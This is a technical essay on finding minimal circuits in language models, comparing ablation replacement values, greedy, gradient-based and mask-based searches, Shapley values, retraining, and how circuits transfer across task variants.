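For compression, the component should be one an engineer can delete, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. The replacement should be zero or another constant. A constant can go into the next layer's bias, so the reduced model runs by itself. Resampling is unsuitable because it needs a second input every time the model runs.

To explain how a model chooses between two answers, it makes sense to ablate connections by replacing their activations with those from prompts that differ only in the relevant detail. The resulting circuit leaves out everything the two prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues recommend using means over the three-name prompts to find out how GPT-2 picks the right name when the context already calls for a name. They recommend zeros if the circuit should also include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all. A mean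 over general text is a compromise, since it removes most of what is specific to the task without setting every component to zero. Gao and colleagues report that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than copying activations from another prompt.

Optimal ablation is suitable for finding how few components could support a behaviour if the rest did as little harm as possible. It is less suitable for showing that the model normally ignores the rest. Showing that requires partial removals in many combinations, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' work, and will usually produce a larger core. If a core is meant to support a general claim about the model, experimenters should at least evaluate it again with a second replacement value, which requires no new search.

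## Searching for the smallest set that still works

After choosing the components and their replacement value, an experimenter still has to find the core. A model with n components has 2^n subsets, because each component can be either kept or removed. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections. But in the graph that *Circuit Condensation* uses, GPT-2 Small has 2,041 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the number of subsets has 615 digits. Practical methods therefore test a tiny fraction of the subsets and rely on assumptions about the rest.

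### Greedy removal

The best-known greedy method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, trying to remove one connection at a time. At each connection, ACDC substitutes the activation from a counterfactual prompt, also called a corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the intact model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

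KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, q(t) is the reduced model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models' predictions are identical, and it grows as they differ more. If removing the connection raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC discards the connection permanently. Otherwise it puts the connection back and moves on to the next one.

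The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on five models from the open Pythia family and used a threshold of 0.000631 for the one with 160 million parameters. ACDC removed 10,071 of that model's 11,467 connections. The divergence reached 0.28, whereas it would have reached about 6.4 if every removal had increased it by almost as much as the threshold permits.

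With ACDC, the experimenter picks τ, checks the resulting circuit size and loss, and tries another value if they are unsatisfactory. ACDC does not search for the smallest circuit within a given tolerance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 thresholds per model and chose one by circuit size, divergence and accuracy. Circuit size depended heavily on the threshold. For the 410-million-parameter model, the chosen threshold kept 3,444 connections, while the next lower one kept 5,949 and the next higher one kept 2,073.

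Greedy removal can also miss the minimum because it never reverses a removal. Suppose a model can do a task with component D alone, or with E and F together. If the search tries removing D first, E and F are still enough, so it discards D and ends with two components. If it tries E first, it ends with D alone. Components that cancel each other cause a different failure. In Hadad and colleagues' exclusive-or model, a greedy search that starts from all six parts can remove only v6, because removing any other single part spoils the output. The search stops at five parts, although v1 alone would be enough.

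### Ranking connections by gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, and single searches in the Pythia study took up to three and a half hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from 2024, estimates all the effects at once instead of measuring them. For each connection it computes

estimated change in m = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂x

where m is the score, a is the activation that the connection normally carries, a′ is the activation from the corrupted prompt, and x is the input of the component that receives it. The gradient ∂m/∂x is the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every connection in the model.

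A gradient gives the slope only near the current activation, which can be misleading. Suppose the score equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing it lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a refinement called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In this example the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the change of −3 in the activation gives −1, the actual change in the score.

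The estimates are less accurate in a real model. On a small graph of GPT-2 with 325 connections, *Circuit Condensation* compared the effects estimated by its version of EAP-IG with those measured by replacing connections one at a time. The rank correlation was 0.545, compared with about zero for a random ranking. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding which connections to examine first, but they rank many of them in the wrong order.

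After scoring, the experimenter keeps the k connections with the highest scores. This method considers each connection's estimated effect on an otherwise intact model and assumes that these effects add up, so even perfect estimates would not guarantee a minimal core. Two backup copies can both score near zero because the model still works when only one is removed, and the experimenter then drops both. The top k connections may also fail to form a path. A connection into an attention head is useless if the top k include no connection out of that head.

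### Learned masks

Learned masks treat the whole circuit as a single optimization problem. Each connection i gets a number z_i between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal activation to let through, with the replacement value making up the rest. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize

difference from the full model + λ Σ z_i

The second term penalizes every connection kept, so the method keeps a connection only if it reduces the difference by more than about λ. Because the masks change together, the method can keep two connections that are useful only in combination. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the mask method that Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024 found circuits in GPT-2 with fewer than half as many connections as ACDC or EAP needed for the same faithfulness. The method also worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

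However, gradient descent can settle on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even when a much smaller circuit exists. The result also depends on λ, the learning rate and the starting values. At the end, the experimenter must round every mask to 0 or 1, which can harm performance if the circuit relied on values in between. Bushnaq and colleagues' objection, that this training never tests the discarded components in other combinations, also applies.

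### The methods compared at equal size

Circuits from different methods usually differ in size, and it is easier for a larger circuit to be faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections. In its word-copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. In the four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%.

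This result is surprisingly poor, given that EAP-IG had the best average performance of the circuit-locating methods on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from the design of the equal-size test. It used circuit sizes at which ACDC already worked well, because the experimenters had tuned ACDC's threshold for that purpose. The scoring was also strict. The right word had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so a circuit that only raised it above one specified alternative would fail.

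EAP-IG recovered when the experimenters allowed it more connections. In the larger models, it needed 14–27% of the whole graph to reach half of the full model's accuracy, three to five times as many connections as ACDC. Its ranking was informative but a poor guide to where to stop cutting. ACDC has an advantage near the minimum because it tests each removal with all the earlier removals in place. It can therefore detect when a connection has become the last remaining route for some piece of information, which a ranking made on the intact model can't do.

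The two methods also chose quite different connections. Of the connections chosen by at least one method, between 28% and 60% were chosen by both. The search alone therefore can't establish that either set is the circuit.

Every ACDC circuit in the study did better than all of 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This comparison is needed to rule out that a circuit succeeds simply because it keeps enough of the model running. The random sets are rather easy to beat, though, because the experimenters drew the connections from the whole graph without requiring them to join up, so most sets probably have few unbroken paths from the input to the output. Beating them shows that the choice of connections matters, but not that the circuit is close to minimal.

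### Backup components and the Hydra effect

Redundancy is a problem for all these searches because it hides a component's contribution from any test that removes one component at a time. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found it in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, where "backup name movers" take over when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally copy the right name to the output. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation more generally and called it the Hydra effect. When they removed an attention layer from a language model, later layers changed what they computed and partly compensated for the missing layer.

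*Through the Looking Glass* measured how much a model compensates in this way. A token's logit is the exact sum of the components' direct contributions. If nothing else in the model changed, removing a group of components would lower the logit by the sum of their contributions. In a model of GPT-2 Small's design, removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors lowered it by only 42–50% of that sum. The remaining components, whose inputs had changed, made up the rest.

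Deleting one component at a time can make a component look unimportant even when no other component compensates for its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* analyses cases like the following. Two components each add a number to a total, and the model answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Each contributes 3 on prompt P and −1 on prompt Q, so the totals are 6 and −2. Deleting either component leaves totals of 3 and −1, so neither answer changes. But copying one component's value from P into the run on Q gives 3 − 1 = 2, which changes the answer on Q from no to yes.

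The deletion test suggests that neither component matters, while the copying test suggests that either one can decide the answer. The results differ because the tests measure different quantities. If a component contributes c(P) on prompt P and c(Q) on prompt Q, copying its contribution from P into Q changes the total on Q by c(P) − c(Q), while deleting it changes that total by −c(Q). In a redundant system, copying tends to overstate a component's importance and deleting tends to understate it.

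The memory agent from earlier, which needs A and either B or C when the goal is hidden, has the same problem. Removing B from the complete agent changes nothing, but adding B to an agent that has only A raises the score from 0 to 1, so no single removal or addition can measure B's importance. Removing B and C together shows that the agent needs at least one of them, but GPT-2's 2,041 connections form more than two million pairs to test. Testing pairs would also fail if the agent had a third copy of the memory, because removing any two copies would then change nothing.

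### Multi-lesion analysis and the Shapley value

In 2003 Ranit Aharonov-Barki and colleagues addressed this problem in small neural networks that control simulated agents. They developed multi-lesion analysis, which disables many combinations of neurons and records the agent's performance under each. An algorithm then assigns each neuron a contribution, so that the sum of the working neurons' contributions predicts the agent's performance.

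For the memory agent with a hidden goal, contributions of 2 for A and 1 each for B and C fit perfectly if the agent succeeds whenever the total is at least 3. But contributions of 5, 1 and 1 with a cut-off of 6 fit just as well, and they make A look far more dominant. Later multi-lesion work instead used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. It assigns exactly one set of contributions to any complete table of scores.

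To compute it, start with no components and add them one at a time in some order. Credit each component with the change in score at the moment it joins, then average its credit over all possible orders. For component i among n components, this comes to

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (score of S with i − score of S without i)

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

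The agent has three components and therefore six orders.

| Order of joining | Component whose arrival brings success, goal hidden | Same, goal visible |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | A | A |

With the goal hidden, A gets a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. With the goal visible, A gets 1 and the others get 0. The Shapley value therefore credits B and C for shared work that single knock-outs missed, since those gave them nothing in either condition. The values also depend on how often the environment hides the goal. If it does so in a share h of the trials, A gets 1 − h/3 and B and C get h/6 each. On a benchmark that hides the goal in one trial out of ten, each copy of the memory gets less than 0.02.

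A fair division of credit still doesn't identify a minimal core. If the agent had ten copies of its memory instead of two, A would get 10/11 of the credit on hidden trials and each copy would get 1/110. An experimenter who discarded every component with less than 1% of the credit would remove all ten copies, and the agent would fail every hidden trial. Shapley values are better for finding which components share a job than for deciding how many to keep.

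Exact values also require a score for every subset, so for larger models researchers estimate them from a random sample of orders. Each order begins by adding components to an almost entirely ablated model, whose scores may have little to do with how the model normally works.

### The core of a single prediction

Most circuit searches look for components that serve a whole task. *Through the Looking Glass* (September 2026) instead asks what one prediction needs, meaning one next token in one context. Its main model has 46,080 components, which are single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads. For predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the paper reports three medians:

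| Question | Median number of components |
|---|---|
| How many carry 90% of the prediction? | 53 |
| How many of the largest contributors must go before the token changes? | 13 |
| How many are enough to produce the token by themselves? | 8 |

The figure of 53 depends on counting contributions with their signs. Suppose two components add 9 and 2 to a token's logit, while a thousand others each add or subtract 0.1 and cancel out. The net contribution is 11, and the two large components are enough to reach 90% of it. If the experimenter ignores the signs, the total is 111, and reaching 90% of it takes 891 components. In the real model, ignoring the signs raises the median from 53 to 23,971.

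The paper treats the cancelling contributions as routine maintenance of the residual stream, not as part of the prediction. Its evidence is that the ratio of downward to upward push is about the same for a token that narrowly missed being predicted as for other candidates. Many of these components would probably count as active under Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter test, because removing only those that push in one direction would change the output.

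The figure of 13 is the number of components that must be removed, starting from the top of the ranking, before the token changes. Some of the 13 may be unnecessary. Some predictions never change, however many components are removed this way. In one check on the main model, only 25 of 39 predictions changed. The median excludes predictions that never change, so it describes the less redundant ones.

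To find the sets of eight, the search starts with the components whose removal changed the token and sets everything else at that position to zero. If the model no longer produces the token, some kept component has usually lost its own inputs, so the search puts back the components that supply them. Once the model produces the token again, the search discards components until removing any single one of those left would lose the token. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal.

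Setting so many components to zero also removes support for competing tokens, which can make the right token easier to produce. The paper therefore excludes the 12% of tested predictions in which the model produced the right token with every component at the position off. In the 115 remaining predictions for which the search succeeded, eight random components never produced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7% of cases. The components that contribute most individually therefore usually don't form a sufficient set. In twelve models from other developers, with up to seven billion parameters, the typical sufficient set had between 2 and 16 components.

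These very small numbers are possible because the environment is a single prediction. A core that has to work on two hundred prompts must include every component that any of them requires, whereas this one needs only the components required for one context. When the experimenter kept one of these sets at a position in another context with a different answer, the model gave the original token 7% of the time, and in 89% of cases it gave neither the original token nor the new context's answer. The components evidently respond to their context rather than always producing the same word, but they are not a general mechanism for predicting text.

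### Why keeping more can work less well

*Through the Looking Glass* found that monotonicity often fails, meaning that adding more of the original model to a set that works can stop it from working. For each prediction, the paper traced which components feed which others and kept progressively larger parts of the resulting graph. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components preserved 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of predictions, respectively. In two of the other three models, keeping more components also sometimes preserved fewer predictions.

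This happens because a keep-only test replaces nearly every component. The model then runs on combinations of activations that never occurred in training, and how unusual they are depends on which components are kept, whether or not those components form the real circuit. Adding a component can also worsen the result if the component that normally cancels its effect is still missing.

Removal has a milder version of the problem. In 11–28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing a few top contributors changed the predicted token and removing more of them restored the original. This rules out using binary search to find the smallest removal that changes the token, because binary search is valid only if the token, once lost, stays lost. In the worst case, its estimate of how many components had to be removed was 25 too high.

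Using zeros as replacement values doesn't seem to be the main reason the sufficient sets are small. In a simpler version of the paper's search, a fixed linear map predicted each layer's output from its input, and these predictions replaced the zeros. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros.

### Training a model to have a smaller core

*Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) changes the model instead of improving the search. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank correction on top of them, similar in form to Fu and colleagues' edits but meant to preserve a behaviour. Each round has four steps:

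1. Rank the remaining connections with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train the correction until the reduced model's next-token probabilities match those of the original model.
4. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task is within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

The study tested this method on four tasks in each of eight models, with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same loop without training gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the trained ones on average. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from changing the weights rather than from ranking the connections again after every cut.

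Testing every subset of connections is impossible in a whole model, but the study did it for the 19 circuits with at most 13 connections, 5,952 subsets in all. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that worked. The loop's careful greedy search missed the minimum in the other eight. Seven of them had one to three connections too many, and the eighth had 12 connections where 3 were enough. The test covered only subsets of the circuits that the loop returned, so smaller circuits made of other connections may exist.

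The study also removed each finished circuit and left the rest of the model running. For comparison, it removed the same number of random connections.

| Task | Median accuracy, nothing removed | Circuit removed | Equally many random connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated word pairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
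| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Chance accuracy is 0.50 on the indirect object and agreement tasks, which each have two possible answers. On agreement, accuracy fell well below chance, probably because the replacement activations came from sentences with the opposite grammatical number and so favoured the wrong verb. Random removal also noticeably lowered accuracy on agreement, so without this control a reader might have attributed the whole drop to the circuit.

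A stricter control replaced each selected head that feeds the final output with another head from the same layer, keeping the circuit's size and the depth of its heads the same. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. This kind of control is more informative than using connections drawn from anywhere in the model, because it rules out the possibility that any head at that depth would work.

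Removing connections one at a time gave much weaker evidence that they were necessary than removing the whole circuit did. The study counted a connection as individually necessary if removing it lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. The median share of such connections was 100% in circuits with at most eight connections, but only 2.5–15% across the four tasks as a whole. In circuits of matching accuracy from the unchanged models, the median was zero. Tests of pairs confirmed that the connections depend on each other, since all 48 circuits tested contained pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

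### What retraining does to the question

Any training after removal changes what the minimum means. Besides the set C, the experimenter may now choose a change θ to the weights, and looks for the smallest C for which some permitted θ satisfies

s(M_{C,θ}) ≥ s(M) − ε

Training can only lower the true minimum or leave it the same, because leaving the weights unchanged is allowed. A smaller circuit is therefore expected after training and isn't evidence that the original model used so few components. Suppose an engineer deletes B and C from the memory agent and trains A until it learns to remember the goal on its own. The trained agent can then work with one component, although the original agent couldn't.

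*Circuit Condensation* takes some precautions against this. It trains the reduced model to reproduce the original's probabilities, errors included, because training on the right answers would let the model relearn the task through whatever connections were left. The finished circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Typically, every connection in a finished circuit was also in the larger circuit that EAP-IG selected in the original. But matching outputs don't guarantee the same internal computation, and the shared connections may carry different information once the weights have changed.

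Training did not make every small circuit work. When the study kept as many connections as in the finished circuit, but chose them at random, and trained the correction for up to 2,000 steps, none of the 32 circuits came within 0.05 of the finished circuit's accuracy. Random circuits of at most 16 connections had a median accuracy of 0.001. In Asiaee's image classifier, by contrast, randomly chosen neurons did as well as any others after retraining. Asiaee removed neurons from only one block, so far more of the network remained for training to use. How much a result after retraining reflects the original model therefore depends on how much was removed and how much the training was free to change.

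For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, EAP-IG's circuit in the unchanged model used 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 to which Wang and colleagues had assigned roles. The condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which had known roles, and dropped three of the eight backup name movers. That loss matters little to an engineer who wants a compact circuit for this task, but it leaves out part of how the original GPT-2 compensates when its usual heads fail.

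## How the choice of test inputs changes the core

Each search described so far returns a core for one particular set of prompts. Suppose one search uses sums written as "10 + 50 =", another uses the same sums in words, and the two return different connections. The model may add in two different ways, or it may add in one way and each search may have picked a different set of connections from several that would work. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how to interpret such differences. Both rely on transfer tests, which evaluate a core on a new kind of input.

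### Reading a transfer matrix

When a task has several variants, a matrix can hold all the transfer tests between them. Each row is a circuit and each column is a set of test prompts, so the diagonal shows how well each circuit performs on its own variant.

A hypothetical model has three removable components, P, Q and R, and performs a task with three variants. Variant 1 requires either P or Q, variant 2 requires both P and R, and variant 3 requires Q. Searches on the three variants return {Q}, {P, R} and {Q}. The searches also keep a few unimportant connections, which vary from run to run, so even equivalent circuits get slightly different scores.

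| Circuit found on | Tested on variant 1 | Tested on variant 2 | Tested on variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Variant 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Variant 3 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The matrix is best read down the columns, because all the scores in a column come from the same prompts and baseline. A borrowed circuit's shortfall is the diagonal score in the same column minus the borrowed circuit's score. Whether a shortfall is meaningful depends on the noise floor, which is how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. We assume a noise floor of 0.05 here.

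The circuits for variants 1 and 3 work on each other's variant, with shortfalls of 0.02 and 0.03, which are just noise. The circuit for variant 2 also works on variant 1, with a shortfall of 0.03, but the circuit for variant 1 falls short by 0.64 on variant 2 because it lacks P and R. The circuits for variants 2 and 3 fail on each other's variant, each with a shortfall of 0.65.

These readings depend on which circuits the searches happened to return. A second search on variant 1 might return {P}, which performs as well as {Q} on that variant but fails on variant 3. The matrix would then show one-way transfer between variants 1 and 3, although neither the model nor the task had changed. An experimenter who ran each search only once could not detect this dependence.

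### Different mechanisms within one task

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks. For the indirect-object task, they replaced the names with labels such as "Person X", added a third person, or inserted a filler sentence. In entity binding, a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what one box contains. They varied the length of the list and which box the question was about. The other two tasks were addition and the completion of repeated sequences. They compared variants that differed in only one of complexity, syntax or the kind of words used.

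For each variant, the researchers ranked the connections with the gradient-based method EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. They estimated the noise floor by measuring how much the same circuit's score varied across random samples of a variant's 200 test prompts. A transfer counted as failed if its shortfall exceeded the noise floor.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
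| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. One of its largest shortfalls came from changing which box the questions were about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth-box circuit did transfer to questions about the first box, scoring 1.22, well above the first-box circuit's 0.80. (The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results give 0.80.)

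A failure in only one direction could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, or that two mechanisms partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three of these involve the last box in the list, three involve the change from names to letters (one in each model), and the seventh compares three-person prompts with filler prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Some barely qualify; in Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth box fell short by 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

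Rai and colleagues also ran single searches on half-and-half mixtures of prompts from two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so you can't tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

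All three circuits had the same number of connections, so a 5% budget must be enough for two mechanisms, and the single-task circuits are probably far from minimal. Not every mixture gave this result, and when Rai and colleagues ranked the connections with EAP, the cruder version of the method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

Rai and colleagues propose keeping mechanisms apart by grouping the prompts before the search. They score every connection on every prompt, cluster the prompts for which similar connections matter, and find one circuit per cluster. No cluster contained prompts from more than one task. The method was less successful within tasks. Of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, four gave cluster circuits that clearly covered different variants, while randomly chosen groups showed a boundary between variants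 in two pairs. The researchers also had to supply the number of variants for these tests, because the automatic rule split the prompts into too many groups.

Gabriel Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the indirect-object task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes their finding that the circuits formed families matching the prompt templates, for example according to which name came first. They also found that the same head could carry different internal signals in different templates while keeping its general role of copying the name, so two circuits can share a component that does not do exactly the same thing in both. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so the families might reflect different mechanisms or only different traces of a single mechanism.

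### Phantom specialization

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the input words are in The Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained. Its main task is the word-copying task described earlier, in which the model is given a sequence of random words and must repeat the word that followed them before. The study used four frequency bands with words of matching lengths, and a control condition that sampled words from all four bands according to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, it drew fresh words three times and ran ACDC, the greedy search, on each draw. With five models, this gave 75 circuits.

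The circuits at first appear specialized by word frequency. In the four larger models, rare words gave larger circuits than common ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, for instance, circuits for the rarest band kept 4.9% of the connections, compared with 4.1% for the most common band. In every model, circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The study measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

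The repeated searches show how much circuits differ even when the band stays the same. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from drawing new words and searching again, and changing the band added only a little.

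The differences in structure had little effect on performance. Averaged over all the bands, circuits were only two to three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. Circuits from different draws of the same band were also interchangeable, even in the largest model, where only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three draws. The study calls this mismatch phantom specialization because each circuit looks specific to one kind of input but does much the same job as the others.

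A shared core explains most of the transfer. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The connections that appeared in all five recovered only 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The memory agent from earlier shows how this can happen. Its two cores for hidden goals, {A, B} and {A, C}, share only A, which fails every hidden trial on its own. The more interchangeable routes a model has, the less likely the overlap of several working circuits is to work.

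The study's main measure of transfer is harder to interpret. It adds a band's "band-specific" connections to the strict core and divides the accuracy gain on other bands by the gain on that band, which gives ratios between 81% and 97%. The study defines these connections as those found in only one condition, and reports that such connections contribute almost nothing. But the gains it reports from adding them equal the whole difference in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit. The added set therefore seems to have included every connection in the full circuit outside the strict core, in which case the ratio mainly restates the finding that whole circuits transfer.

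Averaging over bands also hides a difference between testing rare-word circuits on common words and the reverse. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. The study attributes this to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. A repeat of the experiment on subject–verb agreement fits this explanation, because rare words did not consistently give larger circuits there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Even so, the common-word copying circuits left out connections that the model uses for rare words, at least at the threshold chosen.

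### Keeping connections or keeping components

Whether such omissions show up depends on what the experimenter keeps. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two and replaces the other 48, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because it treats the head as part of the circuit. Source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the search returned.

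In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. The largest model's strict core gave the right answer only about 12% of the time when the other connections were replaced, but looked almost complete at source level. An experimenter who used only source-level scores could conclude that these few connections are the whole mechanism.

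Source-level evaluation is reasonable for testing a claim about which heads a task uses, but not which connections it uses. It is also a poor test of whether a circuit transfers, because the extra connections it keeps can supply whatever the transferred circuit is missing.

### Checking that the method can find two mechanisms

A study that finds no difference between mechanisms needs to show that it could have found one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the text and answer from a table memorized during training.

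Seven models learned both rules. Without using circuit discovery, the researchers tested whether the two rules used different parts of each model. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but spared the memorized answers, and ablating the feed-forward blocks in those layers did the reverse.

The same search and transfer tests gave a very different result on these six models than they did for word frequency. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%, which is close to chance because the test compared the right answer with the other rule's answer.

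This control rules out the worst explanation for the frequency result, that the tests never detect anything. It is weaker evidence about whether the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts, because the two rules in the control were very different and an earlier check had removed the model that did not separate them cleanly. The study estimates that its main comparison could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

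The researchers also used an interchange test, which didn't rely on the discovered circuits, to address the question. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

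This result shows only that the model stores its answers in the same form for rare and common words. The best layer was the last one or close to it, where the model's answer is largely determined, so moving the residual stream there moves the answer regardless of how the model computed it. Two different copying mechanisms would therefore also pass the test if they stored their answers in the same form.

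### Why both findings can hold

The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task also requires copying from earlier in the text, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also removed the ten words between the two occurrences of the sequence, and circuits still transferred well between the short and long versions. Copying seems to use much the same mechanism across a fair range of inputs.

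Rai and colleagues' data include a case that resembles phantom specialization. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, lower than in six of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Yet the two circuits scored the same on each kind of sum, so low overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits could replace each other.

The studies also changed different things about the inputs, and it is quite plausible that only some of these changes bring in different components. Making the words rarer leaves the copying rule the same. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first might change it, because a model could find the first box partly by its place at the start of the list. Replacing names with single letters could affect heads that respond to names.

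Circuit size also contributes to the difference. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the connections, so a variant that needs more connections than another gets a less faithful circuit. ACDC's threshold would instead give that variant a larger circuit, which is more likely to work elsewhere.

The two studies also used different scores. Rai and colleagues measured how much of the model's lead for the right answer a circuit preserves, while the Pythia study counted right answers. If the model has a lead of 4 and a borrowed circuit has a lead of 2 on every prompt, the circuit's faithfulness is much lower, but it may still give the right answer every time. A small drop in the lead can also make many right answers wrong if the lead was small to begin with. Some of the 86 one-way results could look like successful transfer if measured by accuracy.

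The most important difference is in the noise floors. Rai and colleagues' floor measures how much a fixed circuit's score depends on the test prompts, but excludes the variation from running the search again on new discovery prompts. They compared separate searches only on structure. Circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.30–0.48 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. This suggests that the seven pairs differ by more than search noise, but it doesn't show how much their scores would vary between searches.

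That variation could be large. In GPT-2, the circuit found on subject-first prompts scored 0.89 on the filler prompts, while the circuit found on the filler prompts themselves scored 0.56. Both circuits had the same number of connections, so the search on the filler prompts had missed a much better circuit of the same size. The gap of 0.33 is larger than either shortfall (0.27 and 0.13) in the one GPT-2 pair that failed in both directions. The diagonal score, which a circuit gets on the variant it was found on, evidently isn't always the best that variant allows. Part of an apparent difference between variants may therefore come from how well the search did on each.

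### Whether different parts are needed or were merely found

When a circuit found on one variant fails on another, other circuits for the first variant might still work there. Variant 2 needs different parts from variant 1 if no minimal core for variant 1 works on variant 2. If at least one does, any difference between the cores found for the two variants comes from which core the search happened to return.

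Testing every core is impossible, but repeated searches provide some evidence. An experimenter can draw several independent sets of discovery prompts for each variant, find a circuit from each set, and test every circuit on both variants. If every circuit for variant 1 fails on variant 2, while circuits from different draws of variant 2 replace each other easily, the difference is probably real. If some of the circuits for variant 1 succeed, the failures came from which circuits the search happened to find. The searches should differ in method as well as data, since a method that always selects the same one of two backup copies will miss the other.

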